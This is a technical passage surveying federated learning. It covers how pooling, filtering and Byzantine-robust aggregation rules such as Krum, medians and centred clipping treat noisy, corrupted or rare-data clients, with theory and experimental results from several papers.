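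The result has three qualifications. The first is that pooling all the data is nearly optimal when β is 1. This case includes random label flips at any fixed rate below one half, provided the best classifier is one that training could produce. The theorem therefore gives no reason to exclude a hospital whose coding fault flips one label in five. But "nearly optimal" ignores constant factors, which can matter a great deal to a small federation. For example, a noisy dataset may be worth only a third as many clean examples without affecting the convergence rate, because the loss changes only the constant.

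Another result is that ranking the sources by how well they inform the target is enough to overcome the problem. The algorithm pools the most relevant source with the next, then adds the third, and so on. At each stage it rules out classifiers that do clearly worse than the best one on the pooled data, then picks one that survived every stage. With 20 sources and the target's own data, it examines 21 combinations instead of about two million. The ranking can contain mistakes, as long as they do not move sources across the point where adding more stops helping.

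The best combination of datasets may leave out a source even when that source has the same best classifier as the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a pair of datasets in which pooling leaves the target with an expected extra error of at least 0.25, while training on the target's own data gives an error that shrinks as the target grows. When β is 0, their condition holds for a target with 30 examples and a source with at least 7,200. Pooling does no comparable harm to the large source. Here the small client should exclude the large client's data when training its own model, which is the reverse of a server filtering out small clients.

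### How many sources the impossibility result needs

The 2020 proof works only if each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples. For sources with 30 examples, β has to be below about 0.065, which means some labels are very close to coin flips. The proof also requires more than 10⁴⁵ sources when each has ten examples.

*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) removes the limit on examples per source. In its construction, even the better sources have labels close to coin flips, so a larger dataset does not make it obvious which sources are better. The number of sources still has to be at least n^(nβ/(1 − β)), where n is the number of examples in each.

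| Examples per source | Sources needed if β = 0.1 | Sources needed if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 10 billion |
| 30 | about 84,000 | about 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | about 10²² | 10²⁰⁰ |

No group of hospitals comes near most of these figures, but a network of phones with 30 examples each could exceed 84,000. The smallest entries are less informative than they seem, because the theorem concerns rates and omits constants. With so few sources, knowing which ones are good may help only modestly.

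Hanneke and Xu note that pooling is close to optimal when the number of sources grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n. They leave open the cases between that rate and the exponential numbers of sources in the table.

They also give an example where the data alone are enough. One source has informative labels, and the labels from all the others are coin flips. Pooling fails once there are enough useless sources, even if the informative source's labels are clearly better than chance. A different algorithm succeeds by listing, for each source, the classifiers that its data do not rule out, then choosing one that appears on every list. A source of coin flips rules out almost nothing, so it does little harm and the server never has to identify it. This approach relies on all sources sharing a best classifier, so a client with consistently wrong labels could rule out the right answer.

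### When some clients are corrupted

If a faulty or malicious client can send anything, the server needs a different safeguard. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) analysed N sources with m examples each. An adversary sees all the data and replaces the datasets of a fraction α < 1/2 of the sources. The other k sources are honest and draw their data from the same population.

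Their filter compares every pair of sources using the discrepancy measure from the previous section, but without a reference set. A source passes if it is close enough to at least half of the others, and training then uses all the data from the sources that pass. Honest sources differ only through sampling noise, so with a suitable threshold they are close enough to one another to pass. Since honest sources are the majority, any source that passes must be close to at least one of them, which limits the harm it can do.

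When an adversary controls a fixed set of sources, the extra error of the resulting model is at most of order

1/√(km) + α/√m

for many common types of model. The first term is the error from training on all the honest data. The second is the price of corruption, and adding more sources does not reduce it if α stays the same. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that every method has some case in which the error exceeds α/(8m) with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are. The gap between 1/√m and 1/m leaves room for better methods or proofs, but only larger datasets can bring the error to zero.

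The guarantee is of little use for clients with 30 examples. Suppose that two of ten clients are corrupted and the bound must hold with 95% confidence. The part of the full bound due to corruption is then about 1.2, even without the terms for model complexity. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about it. The part due to corruption falls below 0.1 only at about 4,300 examples per client. The filter may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

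Keeping track of which client supplied which data helps. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if a learner merges all the records and ignores their origin, an adversary who corrupts a fraction α of the sources can, with probability above 1/20, keep the learner's error above α/(8(1 − α)), however large the datasets are. With a fifth of the sources corrupted, this bound is about 3%.

The analysis assumes that honest clients all share one population, so it does not protect a client with rare data. When datasets are small, the threshold must be loose to allow for sampling noise, so such a client may pass. As datasets grow and the threshold tightens, the client's difference from the majority becomes clear and the filter rejects it.

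Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, allow honest sources to differ a little. They estimate a probability distribution from batches of n examples, where a fraction α of the batches may be corrupt and each honest batch comes from a distribution within distance η of the target. They cite a lower bound by Qiao and Valiant, which holds for any number of batches:

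error ≥ η + α/(2√(2n))

With a fifth of the batches corrupt, the second term is 0.013 for batches of 30 and 0.004 for batches of 300. If honest batches can differ from the target by 0.05, the total falls only from 0.063 to 0.054, because larger batches reduce the harm from corruption but not the uncertainty caused by differences between honest batches and the target.

Their cleaning procedure comes close to this limit when η is zero, given enough batches. It keeps at least a fraction 1 − α/6 of the honest batches, or about 97% when α is 0.2. In a federation with 80 honest clients, that would still allow it to drop two. Those could be any two under the guarantee, but if honest clients differ, the most unusual ones are the most likely to be dropped.

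### What outside information adds

All these lower bounds describe the worst case, and a real federation may be much easier. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, tested an earlier filter on simulated data with up to 49% of batches corrupt. The filter estimated the distribution nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were bad. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that pooling works well if a fixed share of all the examples comes from sources close to the target. The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that a method using only the data will work on every possible collection of sources, but such a method may still work on typical data.

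Domain knowledge can supply the missing ranking. Staff at a hospital network may know which sites use the same scanner or which site recently changed its coding software. An approximate ranking is enough, so they do not need to estimate any site's flip rate.

A reference set lets the server compare clients with the target population instead of with the majority, but it has to include the rare cases. If 2% of patients have a disease, a reference set of 500 contains about 10 of them. If the model is wrong on 26% of such patients, an error rate estimated from 10 of them has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The server can therefore barely measure how the model does on the group that a client with rare data would help.

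Testing the same 30 examples in ten rounds gives the server less evidence than testing 300 different examples, because the same labels are right or wrong each time. Repeated rounds still help because the model changes. As it improves, its disagreement with the labels should fall towards zero at the client with difficult patients and level off near 20% at the client with flipped labels. The test examples need to be ones the model has not trained on, since a model can memorise wrong labels. The server also has to keep the client in training long enough for this difference to appear. If an early exclusion removes the only hospital with a certain kind of patient, the model may never learn to diagnose those patients, and the hospital's high error rate will seem to justify the exclusion.

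Checking labels directly is far more efficient. If a specialist who makes no mistakes reviews 14 randomly chosen records at a client with 20% flipped labels, the specialist has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. At the client with difficult patients, the specialist would find none. The hospital can do this review itself without sharing any records, but a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the original doctors would miss those errors.

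## How outlier-resistant averaging treats honest clients with rare data

The checks described so far compare a client's labels with a model's predictions, or its data with a trusted sample or other clients' data. Robust aggregation rules use only the clients' updates, so they can treat an honest client with rare data like a faulty one.

### The main rules

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines Krum, two kinds of median and centred clipping. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) also analyses the trimmed mean. In each case, K clients send updates Δ₁ to Δ_K, and the server is meant to withstand up to f bad ones.

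The coordinate-wise median treats each model parameter separately and takes the middle of the K values the clients sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining K − 2f.

Krum compares whole updates. It gives client i the score

score(i) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δₖ‖² over the K − f − 2 clients k whose updates are nearest to Δᵢ

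where ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, and returns the single update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of returning one.

The geometric median is the point v that minimises

‖Δ₁ − v‖ + ‖Δ₂ − v‖ + … + ‖Δ_K − v‖

With unsquared distances, every client has the same pull on the result, however far away it is. Minimising the squared distances instead would give the ordinary average, in which a client's pull grows with its distance.

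Centred clipping starts from a guess v at the average, such as the previous round's result, and returns

v + (1/K) × sum over all clients of (Δₖ − v) × min(1, τ/‖Δₖ − v‖)

The rule counts an update in full if it lies within distance τ of the guess v. If an update lies further away, the rule shortens its difference from v to length τ.

Krum and Multi-Krum are filters because they discard whole updates. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean discard individual values, so they can drop a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for another. The geometric median and centred clipping keep every client but limit each one's influence.

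In a small example, seven honest hospitals train a model with two parameters, the second of which matters only for a rare disease. Two hospitals send the update (1, 0), two send (2, 0) and two send (3, 0). The seventh, the only one that treats the disease, sends (2, 7). The server sets each rule to withstand one bad client and starts centred clipping from (2, 0) with a radius of 2. The last column gives the seventh hospital's relative influence on the second parameter, which is its share of the combined update divided by its share in the plain average.

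| Rule | Combined update | Relative influence of the seventh hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, 1) | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 0) | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | (2, 0) | 0% |
| Krum | (2, 0) | 0% |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six | (2, 0) | 0% |
| Geometric median | (2, 0) | 0% |
| Centred clipping | (2, 0.29) | 29% |

Five of the six robust rules return a model that has learned nothing about the disease. The two medians give exact zeros partly because the example uses tidy numbers. Real updates have some scatter, so a distant client does move the median a little. If the other clients' values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a client at a large distance d moves the average by d/K and the median by about 1.25σ/K. Its influence on the median is therefore about 1.25σ/d times its influence on the average. As the other clients collect more data,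 σ shrinks while d stays the same, so the rare-data client has less and less influence on the median.

### Small clients with ordinary data

A client can also send an update far from the others just because it has few examples. The four heart-disease hospitals have 199, 172, 85 and 30 examples. Suppose again that all patients come from one population, and let s² be the error variance of a single example, now summed over all the parameters. The expected squared distance between the updates of clients i and j is then s²(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ). With many parameters, the actual distances stay close to the expected ones.

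When Krum is set to withstand one bad client, it compares each of the four hospitals only with its nearest neighbour. The two largest hospitals are nearest to each other and score about s²/92 each. The hospital with 85 examples scores s²/60, and the one with 30 scores s²/26, the worst of the four, although its data are as accurate as the others'. Krum would return the update of one of the two largest hospitals, with a variance of s²/199 or s²/172. The plain average with equal weights has a variance of s²/286. Krum is less precise because it uses one hospital's update and discards the other three.

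If Multi-Krum kept three hospitals, it would drop only the smallest. As in the earlier calculation, the result would be more precise than with equal weights but less precise than with size weights, so rejecting a small client with ordinary data does little harm. The harm is large when the client is both small and unusual, and distance alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the noise in updates by having each client send momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which covers about ten batches at their usual setting. This reduces the error from small batches but not the sampling noise, because every batch at the smallest hospital comes from the same 30 patients. The aggregation rule cannot distinguish this sampling noise from a real difference between hospitals.

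### Failure without any bad clients

Robust rules can also fail when no client is faulty or has rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients is split almost evenly between values of +1 and −1. With 11 clients at +1 and 10 at −1, the average is 0.05, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return +1. No client's value is close to the average, so any rule that selects a typical client's value will estimate the average poorly. Larger batches do not help, because the clients really do differ.

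They tested the same failure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and no bad ones (their appendix lists 24). They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, so the most common digit appeared about 500 times as often as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and divided them in order into equal parts, one for each client. With this split, about half of the clients hold only the most common digit, and a single client holds every example of the five rarest.

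| Rule | Accuracy, digits mixed evenly across clients | Accuracy, clients split by digit | Split by digit, with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

The third column of the table shows the failure. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret accuracies below 90% as a sign that the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracies understate the damage because the test images have the same imbalance as the training images. A model that perfectly recognised only the three most common digits would score about 88%, and one that never recognised any of the five rarest could still score about 97%.

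Centred clipping matched the plain average in accuracy, but that does not show how much it clipped. Karimireddy and colleagues set the clipping radius τ to 10 when clients sent gradients without momentum. If every honest update lay within that distance of the starting guess, the rule was the same as the plain average. A wide radius protects clients with rare data but also lets a bad client pull the model further, since one distant client among K can move the result by up to τ/K each round.

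### Averaging in random groups first

The last column of the table comes from bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose as a remedy. In each round, the server takes these steps.

1. It shuffles the updates into a random order.
2. It divides them into buckets of g updates each, with a smaller last bucket if the numbers do not divide evenly.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

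Bucket averages differ less from one another than individual updates do. If the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most ρ², then the expected squared distance between the averages of two buckets that contain only honest updates is at most ρ²/g. The expected value of each of these bucket averages is the average of all honest updates.

With 11 clients at +1 and 10 at −1, buckets of two average to +1, 0 or −1, and mixed pairs, which average to 0, are common. The median of the bucket averages is 0 in more than 99.9% of shuffles, very close to the true average of 0.05.

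However, one bad update can spoil a whole bucket. Suppose 5 of 25 clients (20%) are bad. With buckets of two, up to 5 of the 13 buckets (38%) contain a bad update. With buckets of three, up to 5 of the 9 buckets (56%) do, so a median no longer gives any protection. The operator therefore has to choose the bucket size based on the share of bad clients they expect. If they expect many, they have to use small buckets, even if every client turns out to be honest.

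Small buckets do little for a lone rare-data client. Suppose 20 clients send 0 for some parameter and one sends 21, so the average is 1. With buckets of two, ten of the 11 buckets average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is 0 however the clients are shuffled. The median moves only if more than half of the buckets contain a rare-data client. This requires about 29% of all clients to have the rare data with buckets of two, about 13% with buckets of five, and more than half without buckets.

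In the MNIST test, buckets of two raised accuracy from 80.36% to 95.59% with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.60% to 97.34% with the geometric median. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that bucketing allows models trained with these rules to learn the rarer digits, and the gains are too large to come from the three most common digits alone. But a model that recognised only the six most common digits would score about 98.5%, so either accuracy is possible without learning the rarest ones.

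### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the differences between updates only on average over all shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can put similar clients together and leave the differences as large as before. In the example with 21 clients, a shuffle that leaves no mixed pair and returns +1 happens about once in 1,400 rounds. Less extreme imbalances are more common in federations with more varied updates. Allouah and colleagues argue that bad clients have their best chance to do damage in these rounds, especially as bucketing can multiply the share of bad inputs by the bucket size.

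Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the K − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. In the example with 21 clients and f set to 4, the server replaces each +1 with the average of 11 values of +1 and 6 of −1, which is 0.29, and each −1 with −0.18. The median is then 0.29 in every round. This is usually further from the true average than the result of bucketing, but much closer than the median without mixing, which is +1.

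After mixing, the variance of the honest updates plus the squared shift in their average is provably at most 8f/(K − f) times the variance before mixing, where f of the K clients are bad. This factor is below one only when fewer than a ninth of the clients are bad, so the bound guarantees no reduction for larger shares.

Mixing works less well for the hospital with the rare disease. The six updates nearest to any ordinary hospital's update, including its own, are those of the six ordinary hospitals, so all six mixed updates become exactly (2, 0). The seventh hospital's mixed update keeps 1.2 of its original 7 on the second parameter, and the median or Krum then discards that too. In general, each client's average excludes the f updates furthest from its own. If f or fewer clients share the rare data and their updates lie far from everyone else's, every other client's average excludes them.

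Allouah and colleagues tested mixing and bucketing on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them bad, and recorded each method's lowest accuracy across five kinds of bad behaviour. It was 70% to 79% with mixing and 36% to 43% with bucketing, depending on the aggregation rule used afterwards. Ordinary training without bad clients reached 98%. Bucketing did better than mixing in some individual cases when followed by the geometric median. These accuracies are for the whole test set, not for individual clients or digits.

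### Why some error always remains

Even a better rule cannot remove the problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot tell whether a strange update comes from a malicious client or from an honest one with valuable specialised data.

Suppose ten hospitals each send a server a value for one parameter. Eight send 0 and two send 1, and the server's operator knows that two of the ten are faulty. If the two that sent 1 are faulty, the right answer is 0. But if two of those that sent 0 are faulty, the two that sent 1 are honest hospitals that treat a rare disease, and the average of the eight honest hospitals is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. An estimate of 0 is off by 0.25 in the second case, as is an estimate of 0.25 in the first. An estimate of 0.125 halves the largest possible error but is wrong in both cases.

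Karimireddy and colleagues extend this reasoning to training. Let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are clients for which the squared gradient of the final model remains at least of order

(f/K) × ζ²

when it should be zero. More rounds of training do not reduce this error. Larger datasets don't either if the clients' populations differ, whereas the earlier bound for clients that share one population did shrink with the size of each dataset.

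Allouah and colleagues rate a rule by a number κ, such that the squared error of the combined update never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest updates. They prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(K − 2f), which is one third for the ten hospitals. For Krum and both medians, κ cannot fall below one third even if only one client among thousands is bad, because these rules can fail whenever honest clients form two groups of nearly equal size. As long as the bad clients are clearly fewer than half, the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of the f/(K − 2f) limit by itself, and Krum and the medians do so if the updates are mixed first.

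A rule can come close to this limit without protecting clients that have rare data. When the two hospitals that sent 1 are honest, a rule that outputs 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. The variance of the eight honest values is 0.1875, exactly three times as large, so the rule still satisfies the best guarantee that any rule could offer. More generally, if f honest clients agree with one another and the remaining honest clients all agree on something else, a rule can ignore the f clients completely without exceeding the limit. A rule can therefore be proven optimal for clients whose data differ and still ignore every client with rare-disease data, provided there are no more than f of them.

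A model can avoid the lower bound if it is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, and so do the differences between them. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error can then vanish if the share of bad clients is small enough relative to how much the honest clients differ. They also found that larger networks came closer to meeting this condition. However, the result concerns fit to the training data, and a network can also fit small or mislabelled datasets by memorising them.

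### Honest clients with rare aircraft images

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, directly measured how often Krum and Multi-Krum reject honest clients with unusual data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 200 simulated clients, with ten taking part in each round. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but no Southwest Airlines planes, so they gave ten honest clients pictures of Southwest planes, correctly labelled as aeroplanes. A simulated attacker also took part in some rounds.

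Krum never selected any of the ten clients with the rare aircraft. It uses only one update per round, so it also rejects most ordinary clients in each round, but over many rounds it did select some of those. Multi-Krum sometimes accepted clients with the rare aircraft, but only when several of them appeared in the same round. Its score depends on how close an update is to its nearest neighbours, so a second client with similar data makes the first look less unusual.

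Chance determines whether clients with the rare images take part in the same round. When one of the ten joins a round with nine clients drawn at random from the other 199, at least one more of the ten is present about 35% of the time. A server that samples a few clients per round can therefore reject members of a group that would be large enough to be accepted if they all took part together.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every client took part in every round. They split CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW, again with correct labels. Krum rejected this client for being too different, and the model did poorly on the WOW planes. To measure the harm, they divided the lowest accuracy at any client by the highest. This ratio was lower with Krum than with ordinary averaging, which left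 the model open to attack.

An even split gives each client about 555 images, so the client with the WOW planes had about twice as many examples as any other. Krum rejected the update from what was probably the largest dataset in the federation, because its selection rule does not depend on how many examples support an update. Weighting by dataset size would have given this client about twice the weight of any other.

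Both experiments cover a single image collection and one kind of rarity. Neither includes small clients whose rare images are accidentally mislabelled, a comparison that matters to a hospital network. However, they show that Krum can reject a client even when its dataset is large and correctly labelled.

### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Newer rules claim to cope with differences between clients. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, criticise centred clipping because distant bad clients keep pulling the model in their direction, with an effect that builds up over the rounds. Their rule starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces it with

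v + (1/K) × sum of (Δₖ − v) over the clients within distance τ of v

A client beyond τ gets no weight, whereas centred clipping would only reduce its weight. When v is at the honest average, the theoretical value of τ is √((K − f)/f) times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their root-mean-square distance from that average. If 20% of clients are assumed to be bad, the cut-off is twice the spread, and at 30% it is about 1.5 times the spread.

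The server must estimate the honest spread, and it does so from medians, which largely ignore clients with rare data. For the seven hospitals, the estimated spread is 1, but the true spread is 2.6 when all seven are honest. The cut-off is about 2.4 from the centre, so the rule drops the hospital with the rare disease. Centred clipping would have kept that hospital at 29% of its normal influence.

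With 6 bad clients among 20 on MNIST, the rule's lowest average accuracy across six kinds of bad behaviour was 93.4%, compared with 86.8% for the next best, the coordinate-wise median. In the two tests where the bad updates were smaller than the honest ones, a rule equivalent to centred clipping scored 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than the new rule. This is consistent with the new rule dropping some honest clients, but accuracy alone is not enough to confirm it. The setup also has no client with truly rare data, because all clients have the same number of images and, in these tests, half of each client's images are a random sample of all ten digits.

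Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the clients' weights as something to learn during training. In each round, the server adjusts client i's weight wᵢ to

wᵢ + αβ × (agreement between client i's gradient and the current weighted average) − β × (client i's loss)

where α and β are step sizes and agreement is the inner product of the two gradients. The server then keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the remainder under a cap so that they add up to one. An honest client with rare data is at a disadvantage on both counts. Its gradient agrees less with the average, and its loss is higher, the same problem as with Li and colleagues' loss-based weights. Once its weight reaches zero, its loss tends to stay high. Parsa and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their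 theory, where the error bound grows with the differences between honest clients' losses.

Parsa and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 40% of clients sending updates based on wrong labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the best of the other rules. They write that learned weights improve "representational fairness", but they support this with average accuracy and the share of bad clients detected, not accuracy at individual clients. Even in their most uneven setting, they spread 90% of each class over a group of 20 clients, so no class depends on one or two clients.

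*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) gives each client two scores and multiplies them. The first is high when the client's update is close to other clients' updates, not counting its very nearest and furthest neighbours. The second is high when the updates closest to the client's differ from one another, since a tight cluster may be a group of bad clients working together. In every round, even when every client is honest, the server drops the f clients with the lowest products and weights the rest by their scores.

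A lone client with rare data gets a lower first score because it is far from the others, but a higher second score because it lacks similar neighbours. The first score falls with the square of the distance, while the second rises at most in proportion to it, so a client that is far enough away still scores lowest overall. Several clients with the same rare disease may do no better, because their similarity lowers the second score, whereas it helped them under Multi-Krum.

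Ergisi and colleagues report that their rule keeps models accurate in settings where earlier rules fail. One of their tests splits CIFAR-10 so unevenly that one or two clients can hold most examples of a class. Losing a whole class would noticeably lower average accuracy, since each class makes up a tenth of the test images, but losing a smaller group, such as the Southwest planes within the aeroplane class, might not. Their other test uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, so the clients' data differ naturally. This test includes only writers with at least 350 samples, more than any of the four heart-disease hospitals has.

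## Experiments that exclude clients known to be mislabelled or unusual

If accuracy falls when a server excludes clients, either exclusion was the wrong response or the server picked the wrong clients. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by corrupting some clients' data themselves, so they know exactly which clients to exclude.

*Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) reports experiments that exclude clients known to be mislabelled or honest clients with an unusual class mix. The experiments simulated 100 clients with 200 images each, from either MNIST or CIFAR-10. In each round, ten clients made ten passes over their own data, and the server combined their models with FedAvg. Every result is an average over ten repeats.

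### Honest clients with few classes

In one test, 90 clients held all ten classes in equal numbers, and the other ten held only two, four or seven classes. Tsai and colleagues compared drawing each round's participants from all 100 clients with drawing them only from the 90 ordinary ones. Excluding the ten unusual clients lowered accuracy, and lowered it more when those clients held more classes. Tsai and colleagues call the difference significant but show it only as curves, without accuracy figures.

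The excluded clients held only 2,000 of the 20,000 images. The other 90 clients still had 1,800 images of each class, so the experiment does not show what happens when a server excludes a client with rare data.

Tsai and colleagues report that training took more rounds to converge with the unusual clients included, but they later cite the same experiment as evidence that including them speeds up convergence. Both could be true, because a run that ends at a higher accuracy can take longer to level off and still reach any given accuracy sooner. They do not define convergence or give a number of rounds, so their finding about accuracy is more reliable.

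### Clients with shifted labels

In the other test, 80 of the 100 clients had systematically wrong labels. With the classes numbered from 1 to 10, these clients labelled every image of class 1 as class 2, class 2 as class 3, and class 3 as class 4. A harsher version shifted the first five classes in the same way. Tsai and colleagues chose this kind of error because it had done more damage than random mistakes in earlier runs. In those runs, training failed completely once the shift covered seven classes.

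Here exclusion raised accuracy, even though it left only 20 clients and 4,000 images. Tsai and colleagues describe the gain as significant in two of their comparisons and do not comment on the others. They suggest that the mislabelled samples contributed no valuable information. That may be true, but when three classes were shifted, 70% of the images at the excluded clients had correct labels. Exclusion therefore discarded 11,200 correctly labelled images, almost three times as many as it kept. Dropping only the affected classes would have kept most of them, but Tsai and colleagues did not test this.

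### Why the two results differ

The clients with few classes had correct labels, so their data added information. The clients with shifted labels all had the same labelling error, and they outnumbered the clean clients four to one. Across the federation, 80% of the images of class 1 were labelled 2. With three classes shifted, a model that perfectly learned the most common label for each class would score 70% on a balanced test, and with five shifted it would score 50%.

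Suppose that a fraction m of equally sized clients are noisy, and that each gives the same wrong label to a fraction η of its images in some class. The wrong label outnumbers the correct one when m × η is more than one half. In Tsai and colleagues' test, m × η was 0.8. If only 40 of the 100 clients had shifted their labels, the correct label would still have been the most common in every class, and exclusion might have helped much less.

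Random errors are less harmful because they are spread across different wrong labels. If the 80 clients had instead mislabelled a random 30% of their images, 76% of the labels in each class would have been correct across the federation, and each wrong label would have made up less than 3%.

Gholami, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *OCT-FedSIR*, compared random label errors with confusions between related diagnoses, such as neighbouring grades of diabetic eye disease. They divided three sets of retinal scans among simulated clients and corrupted the labels at 60% to 90% of the clients. Their automatic method flagged every noisy client and no clean ones, so excluding the flagged clients was the same as excluding those known to be mislabelled.

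| Scans | Gain from exclusion, random errors | Gain from exclusion, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Four diagnoses, 30 clients | 11 points | 30 points |
| Four grades of diabetic eye disease, 20 clients | 15 points | 23 points |
| Two diagnoses, 5 clients | 1 point | 2 points |

Exclusion helped more when the errors were systematic, as the calculation suggests. Part of the difference may come from the noise rates, which averaged 65% for systematic errors and 60% for random ones. The gains in the last row may be small because excluding the noisy clients left little data, from only one or two of the five clients.

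### Break-even points for random errors

Averaging results over many noise rates hides the point at which exclusion begins to help. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, makes it possible to estimate that point. The team divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients, and did the same with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Some clients kept their correct labels. At the others, the team changed between 30% and 90% of the labels to a random wrong class.

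The table compares training on the clean clients alone with ordinary FedAvg on all clients. Its last row comes from the retinal scans with four diagnoses. The break-even point is the noise rate at which the two methods have equal accuracy, estimated by linear interpolation between the nearest rates tested.

| Images, and how much class mixes differ | Clean clients | Accuracy, clean clients only | All clients, 30% noise | All, 50% noise | All, 70% noise | All, 90% noise | Break-even |
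|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mildly | 3 of 10 | 82.2% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 40.9% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately | 3 of 10 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 71.6% | 40.2% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, strongly | 5 of 10 | 76.9% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 68.9% | below 30% |
| CIFAR-100, mildly | 5 of 10 | 56.9% | 58.8% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 51.2% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, moderately | 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 57.4% | 56.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 45% |
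| CIFAR-100, more strongly | 7 of 10 | 56.7% | 57.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 53.1% | 42% |
| Retinal scans, mildly | 3 of 30 | 86.4% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 77.9% | 20.6% | 63% |

In six of the seven settings, keeping the noisy clients was better than excluding them until roughly half of their labels were wrong. The exact break-even points are uncertain because the CIFAR accuracies have margins of up to about one percentage point, which could move the break-even point on CIFAR-100 by ten percentage points or more.

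The exception is the CIFAR-10 split with very different class mixes, where training on only the clean clients gave higher accuracy at every noise rate. Label noise is not the main reason, since accuracy with all ten clients was 76.3% even when all their labels were correct, no better than with five. In the other CIFAR settings, the same exclusions would have lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points if the excluded clients' labels had been correct.

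Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, found that accuracy falls linearly as noise increases, but in the first two rows of the table it falls slowly and then sharply. With ten classes, labels that are wrong 90% of the time are no more accurate than random guesses, which are right one time in ten. With four classes, labels reach that point at 75% noise, which helps explain why accuracy on the retinal scans fell from 77.9% at 70% noise to 22.0% at 80%.

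These rates therefore do not apply directly to a yes-or-no diagnosis. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a 50% error rate is equivalent to replacing 56% of the labels with random draws. With two equally common classes, the same replacement would make only about 28% of the labels wrong, so that is the equivalent of a 50% break-even point on CIFAR-10.

### Why the share of clean clients matters

As in the coin-flip example, the less clean data a server has, the more noise it should tolerate, so the break-even point also depends on how many clients are clean. Suppose that k of K equally sized clients are clean, and that a fraction s of the labels at each noisy client are informative, while the rest are random draws. Every client adds about the same amount of sampling noise, but a noisy client adds only s times as much signal. The ratio of signal to noise is then proportional to [k + (K − k)s]/√K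 with all the clients and to √k with the clean ones alone. Keeping everyone is better when

s > √k / (√K + √k)

With three clean clients out of ten, s must be above 0.35, which on CIFAR-10 means a noise rate below 58%. The measured break-even points were 50% and 56%. On CIFAR-100, the formula gives break-even points of 58%, 56% and 54% for five, six and seven clean clients, compared with measured values of 49%, 45% and 42%. Both the predicted and measured values fall as the number of clean clients rises, although the class mix varied too.

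The formula treats training as a simple average, and it is less accurate when clients train for longer between rounds. Morafah, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*, gave 100 clients 450 CIFAR-10 images each and added random label errors to the data of either 30 or 80 clients. In both cases, keeping every client was better at noise rates below 30%, and excluding the noisy clients was better from 40% upwards. The formula gives break-even noise rates of 49% and 62%. Each client made ten passes over its images per round, compared with one in the *FedSIR* experiments, so the models may have memorised more of the wrong labels.

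Morafah and colleagues used an automatic detector instead of knowing exactly which clients were noisy, but the detector's mistakes do not explain every loss in accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 test with 50% noise, exclusion lowered accuracy by 1.3 points even though 98% of the excluded clients were noisy. Their results at low noise rates suggest that removing noisy clients can discard useful signal, although they argue that it removes misleading information instead.

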